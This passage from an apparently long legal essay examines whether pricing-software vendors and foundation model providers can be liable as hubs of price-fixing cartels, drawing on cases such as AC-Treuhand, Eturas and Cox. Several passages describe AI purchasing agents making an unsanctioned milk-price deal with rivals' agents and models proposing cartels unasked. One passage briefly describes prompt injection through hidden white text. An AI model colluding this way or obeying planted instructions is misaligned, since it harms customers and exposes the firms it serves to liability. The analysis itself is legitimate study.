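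The argument is strongest where clients actually make such a promise. But Hovenkamp acknowledges that the Las Vegas hotels were free to reject Cendyn's rates and accepted them most of the time, but not always. His account also barely relies on a rim, whereas courts in the older hub cases required some understanding among the competitors, even if they reached it through an intermediary. Separate promises to a vendor might supply that understanding if each hotel knew about the others' promises. Otherwise, the hotels would look more like the borrowers in *Kotteakos*, who had only Brown in common.

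In *Cartel Management Services*, an article due to appear in 2027, Hovenkamp and Thibault Schrepel propose a way to tell when a vendor has moved from supplying information to running a cartel. They look at whether the vendor implements coordination through delegation, defaults, monitoring or inducements to comply. They argue that American and European law already condemn a vendor that replaces its clients' independent decisions in this way.

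The Atlantic City complaint contains all four elements. It alleges that the hotels delegated their pricing to Cendyn, that Cendyn's rates went into their booking systems by default, that Cendyn monitored how often they overrode those rates, and that its scores and restrictions encouraged them to accept its rates. These features make it easier to hold a cartel together, but a single hotel with no competitors on the system might want most of them too. It might let the rates load automatically to save labour, and use an override score to find out whether its managers do better than the software. The features become much more incriminating if the vendor uses them to stop a hotel from undercutting its neighbours.

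The economist Harrington doubts that sharing data with a vendor is a plus factor. He thinks a client may simply want better pricing, and he quotes the lawyer Bradley Weber, who wrote that a hotel might rationally buy Cendyn's software even if none of its competitors did.

A hotel that has good reasons to buy the service may need a separate reason to let the vendor use its data to help rivals. Suppose the vendor's analysis of a hotel's own data is worth $8 per room each night. Pooling data from all the local hotels improves the forecasts, which is worth another $3, but the hotel loses $2 because its rivals' forecasts improve too. It earns $8 from a private version and $9 from a pooled one, so it would choose pooling without any promise from its competitors.

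If pooling improved the forecasts by only $1, the hotel would earn $7 from the pooled version, less than from the private one. It would then need another reason to pool, such as expecting everyone's rates to rise. It would therefore help a court to know how much the pooled data improved the forecasts and whether the vendor offered a version without it.

This approach would help reconcile Harrington with the Third Circuit, because pooling may have a legitimate purpose at one vendor and not at another. It also makes the vendor's sales pitch important. Harrington says a vendor could show an agreement through its pitch if, for example, it tells each client that the software will produce prices above the competitive level, urges the client to use those prices, and makes clear that the other clients are hearing the same thing. The Atlantic City guests allege something close to that. Such evidence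 can be hard to interpret, though, because a pricing company is paid to talk to its clients about prices.

### A test based on who subscribes

Harrington proposes a price test that does not rely on emails. The test is whether users' average price rises with the adoption rate, the share of competitors in a market that use the vendor's software. He predicts that the price will rise with adoption only if the users have an agreement.

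Suppose one of ten identical hotels cuts its rate and gains nine guests a night, one from each of the others. A vendor that designs its software to maximise its subscribers' combined profit does not count it as a gain when one subscriber takes a guest from another. If the hotel is one of three subscribers, only two of the nine guests come from fellow subscribers, so the cut may still be worthwhile. If all ten hotels subscribe, all nine guests do, and the software will recommend a higher rate. A vendor that serves each hotel independently would count all nine guests as a gain, however many hotels subscribed.

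The casino-hotels signed up over a long period, which the defendants used to argue that there was no common plan. An economist could use the same staggered sign-ups to check whether rates rose each time another hotel joined, after allowing for changes in demand. Without that allowance the test could mislead, because a boom may lead hotels both to buy new software and to raise their rates. In Atlantic City, the guests allege a sudden rise after 2017, although some hotels began using the software as early as 2004. A gradual rise with each new subscriber would fit Harrington's prediction better, unless Cendyn began pooling data only later.

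Once a lawsuit reaches discovery, an expert could test the vendor's software directly. Harrington suggests an audit that varies the demand conditions and the adoption rate. If higher adoption raises the recommended price under most demand conditions, he concludes that the vendor probably designed the software as part of an unlawful agreement.

That conclusion seems too strong where the clients did not know how the software worked. A vendor could choose on its own to design the software to maximise their combined profit, perhaps to advertise better results, and the audit would find the same pattern. The price test has a similar weakness, since programs reacting to each other could have raised margins at the German petrol stations without an agreement. Harrington makes a more modest claim for the price test. He argues that early in a case, a common pricing agent, together with evidence that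 prices rise as more competitors use it, could be enough to avoid dismissal.

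## Whether a foundation model provider can be a hub

Cendyn and RealPage sell software designed specifically to recommend prices. A foundation model provider is further removed from the hotel guest or tenant. Its model may calculate a room rate, but the provider sells the same model to students, programmers and hospitals. No court has ruled on whether such a provider can be the hub of a price-fixing conspiracy. *Antitrust Authorities Rethink Coordination For The Digital Age* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, reported that no case had yet tested decisions by AI agents. The main ruling since then, on the Atlantic City hotels, again concerned a pricing vendor.

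### The argument in five premises

A plaintiff would have to fit the provider into the test that courts developed for film distributors and toy makers. The argument needs five premises:

1. Each rival has a contract with the provider.
2. Each rival knows that the others use the same model.
3. Each rival relies on the others using it.
4. The provider knows that the rivals share an unlawful aim, and helps them achieve it.
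5. This arrangement causes the harm.

The contracts are the spokes, and knowledge and reliance form the rim. The provider would be a member of the conspiracy if it knew of the conspiracy and helped it. A prosecutor would not have to prove harm, because an agreement to fix prices is illegal even if it fails, but customers seeking damages must show a loss.

| | Pooled-data case | Separate-deployments case | Messaging case | Notice case |
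|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with each rival | No, only with the vendor | Yes | Yes, if the chains use no vendor | Yes, on the same condition |
| Rivals know they share the model | They know they share the application | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Rivals rely on sharing it | They rely on sharing the application | No | They rely on the deal, not the model | Unchanged by the letter |
| Provider knows and helps | No sign of it | No | No | It knows, but "helps" is disputable |
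| Sharing the model causes the harm | Mainly the vendor's design does | Possibly in part | Possibly in part | Possibly in part |

Each light-bulb shop has an account with the provider, so its contract is easy to prove. The six hotels have contracts only with the vendor, which may never have told the provider their names.

A light-bulb shop can see what a rival charges but not which model set the price. It might find out if the provider named its retail customers in an advertisement. That knowledge would still do little to prove a conspiracy, since the thieves in the *Kotteakos* comparison all knew they were selling to the same fence, and this did not by itself make them conspirators.

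Reliance is the hardest premise to establish. Each film distributor in *Interstate Circuit* needed the others to accept the cinema chain's terms, but a light-bulb shop would probably choose a good model whatever its rivals chose. It would not need them to choose the same model in order to charge high prices, since shops in Lee's mixed Gemini and Claude markets captured more of the monopoly gain than shops in the all-Claude markets.

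The supermarkets' agents do rely on one another, since a chain that was alone in rejecting the dairy's price might run out of milk. But they rely on one another's promises to reject it, and those promises would be just as useful if the agents ran on different models. The messaging case therefore has a rim but no obvious hub. The provider's servers generated the messages, but the provider did not introduce the chains to one another or propose the deal. The operator of the wholesale marketplace carried the messages, so it looks more like a go-between than the provider does.

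In the notice case, the provider learns what is happening from the consumer group's letter, but the letter cannot create an agreement among the four light-bulb shops. If they had no agreement already, the provider has no conspiracy to join. The dairy's letter puts the provider at greater risk because it describes an actual agreement. The provider's liability then depends on whether continuing an ordinary service after such a warning counts as knowing assistance.

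### Can a model pass on secrets?

A provider's best technical defence is that a model in ordinary use does not carry one customer's data to another. When a light-bulb shop sends its costs and sales, the provider's servers use the model's weights to compute a price from that text, without changing the weights. The next shop's request uses the same weights and contains none of the first shop's text. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) makes the same point about language models in their standard configuration, though the firm thinks providers could still be liable on other grounds.

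The defence weakens if the provider retrains the model on what customers send. If the next version learned from this month's requests by all four shops, its weights might reflect what each shop earned at $1.80, and its advice to every shop could draw on that. Cao and Hu show how retraining on sellers' results could keep prices high without any agreement among the sellers.

The RealPage settlement gives some idea of what enforcers would object to. Its limits on competitors' nonpublic data last seven years, according to FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*. The settlement does not bind model providers, but one that trained on rivals' recent pricing records would be doing what the Justice Department would not accept from a vendor.

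Fine-tuning is less worrying if the provider keeps each customer's version separate. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) describes how a firm uploads its data to the provider's computers, which then host the adapted model. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both sell AI legal assistants, each fine-tuned OpenAI's models on their own legal data. OpenAI's computers handled data from two competitors, but that is different from using one competitor's data to help the other. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thinks this distinction may reconcile the two hotel appeals.

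Data can also travel between customers without any change to the weights. Some agents save notes in a memory store and reload them later. Others use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the request. If all four light-bulb shops' agents used one store, a note such as "we never go below $1.75" could pass from one shop's agent to another's. It would matter most who set up the store and decided who could read it. If the provider had let competitors read one another's notes, it could not use the fixed weights as a defense.

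### A general product with a usage fee

Providers can also argue that they sell a general capability and neither choose nor recommend prices. A model will suggest $1.80 for a light bulb if a shop asks it for a price, but the shop supplies the goal, the cost and the rivals' prices, and decides whether to follow the suggestion.

Lee's Claude agents set identical opening prices, which suggests that the provider's training still affects the answer. But the identical prices are not evidence that anyone at Anthropic intended this effect or knew about it.

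Harrington points out that a typical hub supplies something unrelated to its customers' pricing, so its involvement in their prices is suspicious. A model provider is more like that typical hub than like a pricing company such as Cendyn. It has a better defence than Cendyn if it stays out of its customers' pricing, but a worse one if its sales staff have been telling four competing shops what to charge.

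The defence also fails if the provider sells its own room-pricing application to the six hotels, because it would then be in the same position as any other application vendor. Model companies have their own plans for applications, and Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* warns that developers who threaten those plans could lose access to the models.

Usage fees give a provider little reason to organise a cartel. Suppose four light-bulb shops each send 1,000 requests a month at one cent per request. Each shop pays the provider $10 a month whether bulbs sell for $1.33 or $1.80. For every 1,000 shoppers, the higher price raises each shop's profit from $82 to about $180, and the provider receives none of the increase. If the provider took 5 percent of the shops' profits instead, its income from the four shops would rise from about $16 to $36.

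A provider that charges for usage may still care how hard its customers compete. Qian and colleagues analyse a provider with two competing firms as customers and find that policies promoting price competition can reduce the provider's profit. One likely reason is that firms with thin margins spend less on fine-tuning. Under other conditions, stronger competition benefits the provider, both firms and the firms' own customers. A provider's motive is therefore uncertain. Motive is also only evidence, because a hub that knowingly joins a conspiracy is liable even if it earns nothing extra.

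Rivals also have independent reasons to choose a popular model, such as accuracy, low cost and the ease of finding staff who know how to use it. MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit, even as it revived the case, accepted that there are "independent business reasons to use dynamic pricing software". Those reasons are even stronger for a general model, which a shop can also use for other tasks, such as answering emails.

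The choice would look less innocent if a firm knowingly picked a worse model to match its rivals, as Jo and colleagues describe. Conversations with the provider also matter. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to ask whether they have discussed with an AI vendor which competitors use its tool, in a way that implied the tool becomes more powerful as more of them join. "Thousands of shops use our model" is ordinary advertising, but "Prices will hold if all four of you use our model" is much closer to the letter that the cinema chain's manager sent to eight film distributors.

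### Bob and his binoculars

Enforcers' general answer to these defences is that competitors cannot escape the law by having someone else coordinate for them. The FTC says competitors may not cooperate on prices through an algorithm, even if they never communicate directly. It adds that an agreement to use shared recommendations is unlawful even if each firm keeps some discretion over its prices.

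The comparison with Bob, the petrol stations' consultant, makes the same point. *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?* (Ohlhausen, 2017) introduces him after a story about three petrol stations in a desert town in 1970. One owner climbs a ladder every Monday morning and raises his price by five cents for four hours. He breaks no law, and neither do the others if they decide to follow him. An owner can also legally buy binoculars to read the other stations' signs from his office, even though this makes it easier to match prices. Bob is different because every station tells him its confidential plans.

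The light-bulb shops' agents are closer to the binoculars. Each reads public prices for one shop, although, unlike binoculars, it also suggests how to respond. The hotels' application is closer to Bob, since it has every hotel's confidential figures and sends a rate to each. Ohlhausen's objection to Bob would not apply if he advised four shops but forgot each conversation before the next began, and tried to maximise only the profit of the shop he was advising. In the separate-deployments case, the provider is closer to that version of Bob.

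Lawyers disagree about how far to take the comparison. Goodwin reports that the Justice Department increasingly relies on a "Bob test" that focuses on the coordinated result rather than on anyone's intent. Wilson Sonsini's *What About Bob?* defends the test against enforcers and plaintiffs who argue that machines are fundamentally different from employees. It helps a foundation model provider that a model, unlike Bob, has no memory of its other clients unless someone adds one. But a provider can change the advice that thousands of firms receive by releasing a new version, while Bob can advise only so many stations.

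### Is sharing a model an agreement?

The boldest reply to the provider's defences is that rivals make an agreement by handing their decisions to a common agent. This is correct if they agreed with one another to do so. Holland & Knight (2017) quotes the American agencies' view that when competitors jointly adopt a pricing algorithm, "the anticompetitive agreement is between the firms" and the algorithm is only the means. The agencies did not object to a firm adopting an algorithm independently. If the four light-bulb shops met and agreed to use one model with the same instructions to keep prices up, their agreement would be the rim. The provider would be part of it only if it knew of the agreement and helped.

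The reply is weaker where each firm made its own decision. Its supporters can cite *Meyer v. Kalanick* (2016), in which a federal court in New York let Uber customers pursue a claim that the app's pricing algorithm had fixed fares among drivers. David Fisher of the American Antitrust Institute wrote in the magazine Antitrust in 2025 that the customers had plausibly alleged that the app stopped drivers from competing on price. But a light-bulb shop has given up much less than those drivers, because it can override its agent, rewrite the instructions or switch to another model at any time.

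That also limits Hovenkamp's argument in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that the Ninth Circuit was wrong about the Las Vegas hotels. His theory that a vendor can run a cartel through separate promises requires firms to promise to follow the vendor's prices. The shops have promised the provider only to pay their bills and obey its terms of service.

Fisher wants courts to go further and treat some tacit collusion as an agreement. He draws on Judge Richard Posner's argument that a firm's price increase is an implicit offer, which its rivals accept by matching it. The classic objection, from the former antitrust enforcer Donald Turner, is that a court has no sensible order to make, since it cannot tell firms to ignore their rivals' prices. Fisher replies that when a shared algorithm manages the cartel, a court could ban the algorithm.

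A ban is practical for a tool like RENTmaximizer but less so for a foundation model. A judge could order the four light-bulb shops to price with different models, and in Lee's experiment the market with four different models captured only 2 percent of the monopoly gain. But the same experiment suggests that prices could go up if the judge only ordered two of the shops to switch from Claude to Gemini. The judge would have to know which models compete with which and check again after every new release.

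### When the agents make the deal

In the messaging case, nobody disputes that the three supermarket chains' agents made promises to one another. But an agent is software and cannot be a party to a legal agreement, so the promises must be attributed to the chains, to somebody else or to no one.

In the EU, the chains would probably be liable, because the European Commission treats an algorithm like an employee under the firm's direction or control. American courts could use a similar comparison. If a human buyer for one chain had made this deal with the buyers for the other two, the chains could not avoid liability just because their managers had not heard about it. But a human buyer knows what he is agreeing to. When software makes the deal, the chains can argue that nobody had the "conscious commitment to a common scheme" that American law requires.

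*The robots are coming* (McCormick and White, 2026) considers who would be responsible if agents formed a cartel. The two British barristers think a person who tells an agent to deal with other agents and delegates a decision such as pricing to it could be liable under competition law. Much would depend on what that person knew. The supermarkets delegated their purchasing and let their agents use a marketplace where rivals could contact them, but no employee told an agent to contact a rival. However, the supermarkets could have read the messages, and they benefited from the deal.

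Prompers and colleagues expect authorities to ask whether a firm could have foreseen its agent's behaviour. Experiments in which models propose cartels unasked make that behaviour easier to foresee. A firm that has read about them and still gives its agent an unmonitored messaging channel will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen collusion.

But an agent's behaviour does not always come from its owner. Prompers and colleagues warn about prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material an agent will read, for example in tiny white letters on a white web page. If a rival had planted the idea of the milk deal this way, the chain might look more like a victim than a conspirator. Conduct that looks autonomous may also come from a person. In February 2026, a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, urged agents to start building cartels, but McCormick and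 White note that people can tell their agents what to post there.

None of this makes the provider a party to the supermarkets' deal. Suppose a staffing agency sends one trained buyer to each chain, and the three buyers fix the price of milk. Each buyer acts for the chain where he works, and the agency does not join the deal merely because it trained all three. If it trained them badly, the complaint against it would be negligence. McCormick and White likewise suggest that a failure to build in guardrails might support a claim in contract or tort, the law of civil wrongs.

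### Do identical weights make one decision-maker?

The staffing comparison leaves out the unusual fact that the three agents have identical weights. It is as if the agency had sent the same person to all three chains, in which case one decision-maker bought milk for the whole market.

That description could help either side. The defendants could argue that nobody can conspire with himself. American law treats a company and its wholly owned subsidiary as incapable of conspiring together. The dairy could answer that Section 1 exists, in Fisher's summary of the Supreme Court's view, to protect independent centres of economic decision-making, and that the shared model had replaced three such centres with one.

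Agents with the same weights don't behave like one decision-maker, though, because they receive different instructions, see different histories and produce partly random outputs. In half of Lee's all-DeepSeek markets, the agents undercut each other, and Xu and colleagues found only a very weak link between the bids of agents on the same model.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites some evidence on the other side, from research on workplace tasks in which models from the same family converged on the same choice more often when they could not communicate. In theory, firms that share a decision rule should also find it easier to settle on a common price and predict one another's responses. An agent that knew its rivals used the same model could predict their behavior by working out what it would do in their place. A deployer that told its agent to reason this way would be using the shared model strategically,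 and a plaintiff's lawyer would be more interested in those instructions than in the model's weights.

Ownership probably matters more in law than any of this. The three chains have separate owners and separate profits, so they remain three businesses that can agree with one another, even if copies of one model do their buying.

### Why the vendor is the likelier hub

An application vendor usually knows that its clients compete, because it sells to one industry and often to one town. It chooses which data to combine, whether to maximise each client's profit or the group's, and how hard to make it for clients to reject a recommendation. Saravia and Gilbert observe that in the pricing-software cases, the alleged coordination is intertwined with the service the vendor sells. The provider of the underlying model makes none of these choices and may see only requests from the vendor's account.

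A vendor can face regulatory action over an ordinary product feature. According to the law firm Bristows, the Danish competition authority issued a formal warning in May 2026 over an AI accounting assistant that benchmarked its users' fees. In one example, the assistant suggested that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charged less than the local average.

Suppose an assistant advises carpenters who charge less than the average to raise their price to it. If three carpenters charge 400, 500 and 600 kroner an hour, the average is 500, so the cheapest raises his price to 500. The average is now 533, and two carpenters are below it. If they keep following the advice, all three will end up charging close to 600. This can happen even if the carpenters don't know about one another. Whoever designed the assistant made the decision to compare their fees, whichever foundation model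 it uses.

Vendors that write a cartel's rules into software can be liable alongside their clients. Ezrachi and Stucke, in *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment* (2024), describe a Spanish property-listing system that rejected any home whose estate agent charged a commission below 4 percent and displayed a pop-up message explaining why. The Spanish authority fined the IT companies that created the software as well as the estate agents' franchisers. A foundation model provider would be in a comparable position if it had built such a rule for the estate agents, but not if they had only used its model to write their property descriptions.

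A vendor can be a hub for buyers too. In litigation over MultiPlan, whose system recommends what health insurers should pay doctors and hospitals, a federal court in Illinois inferred a possible agreement among the insurers. Fisher explains that the court relied partly on the fact that the insurers shared sensitive data through MultiPlan. The dairy would have a similar argument if the supermarkets had bought a purchasing tool that pooled their milk contracts.

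### More than one hub

Ezrachi and Stucke argue that competition between vendors may not solve the problem, because the vendors' pricing tools can learn to collude tacitly with each other. If half the hotels in a resort use one tool and half use another, the two tools may learn not to compete for guests by undercutting each other. Ezrachi and Stucke call this secondary algorithmic tacit collusion. The primary market is the one where hotels or petrol stations compete for customers, and the secondary market is the one where vendors compete to supply those businesses with pricing.

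They imagine 100,000 petrol stations in the north-eastern United States that leave their pricing to four vendors, each handling 25,000 stations. In a large city, dozens of independent stations would normally find it very hard to keep prices up without an agreement, but here only four algorithms set the prices. Each can monitor prices at its competitors' stations and learn which vendor controls which group. If one vendor starts discounting in Boston, the other three can undercut its clients there while keeping prices high elsewhere. Each vendor may conclude that a price war would only reduce its own clients' profits.

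A central organiser seems to help larger groups collude. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a study of American cartels successfully prosecuted between 1910 and 1972. Those with a trade association had a median of fourteen members, and those without one had a median of six. This fits the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, in which two or three agents sustained high prices without a hub but five mostly could not.

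There is less evidence of collusion between vendors. Ezrachi and Stucke rely on the study of German petrol stations, where margins in two-station markets rose by nearly 38 percent after both stations adopted pricing software. The stations could choose from several vendors, but the study did not focus on which station used which. On the Dutch shopping site Bol.com, sellers used at least six pricing tools. Researchers examined about 2,800 products there and found that the main displayed price hardly changed when one seller used a tool but rose when two did. In both studies, the sellers' algorithms could have been reacting to each other without any strategy by the vendors.

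If vendors collude tacitly, their conduct is even harder to challenge in law than that of a single hub, because tacit collusion is lawful between vendors, just as it is between petrol stations. Ezrachi and Stucke therefore expect it to be harder to prosecute than the conduct alleged against RealPage and Yardi, and they see merger control as the main way to prevent it.

The foundation model market has some features of the market Ezrachi and Stucke describe. Brookings calls the model companies oligopolists that sell near-commodity products. But Ezrachi and Stucke's vendors set prices for their clients and watch how other vendors' clients respond. A model provider normally does neither, and it competes to sell access to its model rather than its customers' products. The high prices in Lee's mixed markets came from the models' own tendencies, not from any strategy by Google or Anthropic.

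The hub theory would also be harder to apply if competitors used models from different providers. If two light-bulb shops used Claude and two used Gemini, neither provider would have a contract with all four. A plaintiff would need evidence connecting Anthropic with Google, or the shops with one another. A high price for light bulbs would not show either connection.

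## Liability for knowingly assisting

A provider that did not help organise a cartel could still be liable for knowingly assisting it. The question arises in the notice case, where the provider keeps serving three supermarket chains for six months after the dairy's lawyers show it that the chains' agents have agreed to limit the price of milk. European law treats some helpers as participants in the cartel. American courts have become reluctant to hold the seller of an ordinary service liable just because it knew what a customer was doing.

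### A consultancy that kept a cartel running

The leading European case concerns AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy that did administrative work for trade associations. From 1993 to 2000 it worked for producers of heat stabilisers, additives for plastics. The producers fixed prices and divided up sales and customers. AC-Treuhand organised and attended their meetings, supplied them with sales data and offered to mediate their disputes. It did not make or sell stabilisers, but the European Commission fined it €174,000 for each of two infringements.

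The consultancy AC-Treuhand argued that Article 101 covers only firms that give up some of their own freedom to compete, and that it had no such freedom to give up in a market where it did not trade. Nils Wahl, the advocate general who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union, also thought such a consultancy could not be liable, according to Lexgo. The court disagreed in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015). It said that under AC-Treuhand's reading, the authorities could not stop a firm from actively contributing to a cartel if the firm's own business lay in another market.

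Under the court's test, the Commission must show that the firm intended its own conduct to contribute to the cartel's aims. It must also show that the firm knew what the others were doing or planning, or that it could reasonably have foreseen this and was prepared to take the risk. AC-Treuhand met both requirements. The producers had hired it to help them fix prices and share the market, and it acted "in full knowledge of the facts". The court therefore rejected the claim that it had supplied "mere peripheral services".

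A model provider's services look much more peripheral. Suppose a cartel meets in a hotel's conference room. A manager who rents out the room without knowing what the meetings are for is not part of the cartel. If he finds out and starts circulating the members' sales figures, he is doing what AC-Treuhand did. The case is harder if he finds out and only keeps renting out the room. The provider is in that position after it receives the dairy's letter.

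Under the judgment, a firm that attends a cartel meeting without openly objecting or reporting it can be liable, because its silence encourages the others and makes the cartel harder to discover. This might help the dairy, which could argue that the provider was present at every exchange because its servers generated the messages. But a competitor's silence at a meeting suggests to the others that it will go along with the plan, while the supermarkets do not need the provider's approval. Also, nobody at the provider had read the messages before the letter arrived.

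The provider would gain little by arguing that no authority has yet fined an AI company on this basis. AC-Treuhand similarly argued that it could not have foreseen its liability. According to a post on LexBlog, the court replied that a professional firm should take special care in judging the legal risks of its business, with a lawyer's advice if necessary. The post also says that the legal maximum of 10 percent of the firm's annual turnover had reduced AC-Treuhand's fine. For a provider with sales of €20 billion, that maximum would be €2 billion.

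### An unread message and a shared adviser

Eturas ran an online booking system for Lithuanian travel agencies. In August 2009, its administrator announced through the system's internal mailbox that online discounts would be limited to 3 percent, starting less than two hours later. The software then reduced larger discounts automatically, although an agency could take extra steps to restore them. The Lithuanian competition authority fined the agencies, and it also fined Eturas for facilitating the arrangement, even though Eturas was not active in the market concerned.

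Some agencies said they had never read the message. In its 2016 judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the Court of Justice held that proof that the message was sent was not enough to show that an agency knew about the cap. If there is other evidence, a court may presume that the agency knew, but the agency must have a realistic chance to rebut this. If an agency knew and did not object, a court may presume that it took part in the arrangement. The agency can rebut that presumption by showing that it objected to Eturas, reported the cap to the authorities or regularly gave larger discounts.

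The dairy's lawyers could face the same problem if they emailed a general support address, because the provider might be able to show that nobody opened the message. In the notice case the provider acknowledged the letter, so it cannot make that argument.

*Eturas* also suggests that a provider should be careful how it responds. Suppose a consumer group complains about the light-bulb prices, and the provider forwards the complaint to all four shops in one email. Each shop now knows that its rivals' agents are also holding the price at $1.80, and that the rivals know this too. If all four carry on as before, an authority might argue that they have tacitly accepted a common price. Warning each shop separately about its own agent would be safer.

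*VM Remonts* (2016) concerned when a firm is liable for its outside adviser's actions. A company bidding for a Latvian public contract hired an adviser to help with its bid. According to the law firm Noerr, the company did not know that he was also working for two competitors. He used the company's draft prices to write the competitors' bids, setting one 5 percent below the company's and the other 5 percent below the first.

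The Court of Justice refused to treat an independent adviser like an employee, whose acts automatically count as the firm's own. Sanchez-Graells, in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, quotes the three situations in which the client can be liable: the adviser was in fact working under the client's direction or control, the client knew about the collusion and intended to contribute to it, or the client could have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk.

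This test applies most directly to firms that buy AI services. The six hotels in the pooled-data case would not automatically be liable if their vendor had secretly used one hotel's rates to advise another. They would face liability if they knew about the pooling and wanted it to keep rates high. The supermarkets have a weaker defense because their agents count as under their control.

Sanchez-Graells objects to the condition about foreseeable collusion. The court adapted it from a case in which the firm had attended cartel meetings and could predict from what it saw there how the others would behave. A client that attended no meetings could only guess at what its adviser might do. The court's wording in *VM Remonts* also does not mention any intention to contribute, so a firm could be liable for mere carelessness about an obvious risk.

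The same objection would help a provider before it receives the dairy's letter, because experiments showing that models sometimes propose cartels do not show that these three chains' agents will form one. Once the letter arrives, the provider no longer has to predict whether they will.

### Four signs of awareness

DLA Piper suggests four signs that a provider was aware of its customers' collusion:

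1. It advertised the model as useful for collusion, such as achieving a large price increase across a market.
2. It licensed the model to direct competitors for a purpose that was evidently anticompetitive, such as secret coordination.
3. It received complaints about anticompetitive conduct and failed to act on them.
4. Its internal documents show that it knew of the risk but did not take appropriate steps.

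The advertising and the licences would be the most damaging, because they suggest that the provider knew about the collusion and wanted it to succeed. Neither is present in the four test cases. A provider that advertises "better pricing decisions for retailers" is not promising to help them collude.

The notice case fits the third sign because the dairy complained and the provider did nothing for six months. If the provider had investigated the complaint and found it mistaken, that would have counted as acting on it, even if the provider kept serving the chains.

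The internal documents should be treated more cautiously as evidence of awareness. If a report that a model had colluded in a test were enough to prove awareness, any provider that found this problem and could not fully fix it would appear to know about every cartel its customers formed. A memo about particular customers would be much stronger evidence, especially if its author named the supermarkets and wrote that closing their accounts would cost too much revenue.

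DLA Piper's version of the legal test is slightly looser than the court's in *AC-Treuhand*. The firm thinks a provider could be liable if it knew or should reasonably have known that its system was helping competitors to coordinate, but the court also required an intention to contribute. The four signs can therefore establish that the provider knew about the milk deal but still leave doubt about whether it intended to contribute.

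DLA Piper recommends that providers ban anticompetitive uses in their terms of service. Such a ban might help show that a provider did not intend to assist a cartel. But the firm warns that a contract generally cannot exclude liability under EU competition law, and a ban would be less persuasive if the provider ignored a well-documented breach.

### Collusion under the EU's AI Act

The EU AI Act may require some providers to consider collusion before anyone complains. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the most advanced models. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and report serious incidents. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can help decide whether it belongs in this category, so the duties are relevant to the models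 behind agents.

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. An appendix to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists model tendencies that may give rise to systemic risk. They include "colluding" with other AI models and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties a person would have in the same situation. Under the code, providers should consider these tendencies when identifying systemic risks, but not every instance counts as one.

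The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Cartels are not on the list, so they would have to meet the general definition. Under that definition, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

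A milk deal in one region is too small to qualify as a systemic risk. A model update that discouraged thousands of shops' agents from cutting prices might have a large enough effect. But the risk would also have to be specific to the most advanced models, and in Lee's experiment some of the cheapest models captured most of the monopoly gain. A stronger case would involve agents that negotiate and police secret deals over many months, provided that only the most advanced models could do this. DLA Piper thinks serious breaches of competition law could arguably count as a systemic risk, but calls the question unsettled.

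The reporting rules are a poor fit too. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents such as deaths, cybersecurity breaches, disruption to critical infrastructure and serious harm to health, property or the environment. A low milk price costs the dairy money, but that loss would be hard to classify as serious harm to property.

The Commission's power to demand information or order a recall was due to start on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A breach of the AI Act alone would not make a provider party to a cartel. But a risk assessment that discussed collusion among purchasing agents could become evidence in a cartel case, because it is the kind of internal document DLA Piper describes.

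### Selling sugar and selling morphine

American courts have long distinguished a seller who knows about a buyer's crime from one who joins it. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had supplied sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers. The Supreme Court held that they were not guilty of conspiracy. Even if they knew the goods would go to illegal stills, prosecutors had not shown that they knew of the distillers' conspiracy, let alone joined it.

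*Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943) had the opposite outcome. A mail-order company sold a doctor in a small South Carolina town thousands of morphine tablets a month. Federal officials had warned it that an average doctor needed only about 400 smaller tablets a year. The company promoted bulk sales at a discount and kept filling the doctor's orders for years. The Supreme Court upheld its conviction, finding that it had gone beyond knowledge and indifference to active cooperation from which it profited. The Court also stressed that morphine, unlike sugar, is a restricted product, so unusual orders should make a seller suspicious.

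Access to a foundation model is more like sugar. Thousands of firms buy it for lawful purposes, and a supermarket that sends many requests is not suspicious. The dairy's letter is stronger evidence of knowledge than the evidence in *Falcone*, because it informs the provider of the agreement itself. To make the case resemble *Direct Sales*, however, the dairy would need evidence that the provider encouraged the deal, for example that one of the provider's engineers set up an alert to notify the other chains whenever one of them accepted a rise above two percent.

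### Aiding and abetting after *Cox*

Someone who never joins a conspiracy may still be liable for aiding and abetting, or deliberately helping another person commit a wrong. The closest recent comparison to the notice case is a copyright lawsuit against Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. In roughly two years, Cox received 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to share music illegally. It sent warnings and suspended some accounts. According to the music companies that sued it, Cox permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion.

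All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for Cox in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). The seven-justice majority held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or that the service had no significant lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the majority seems to have rejected an older test based on knowledge of the infringement and a material contribution to it.

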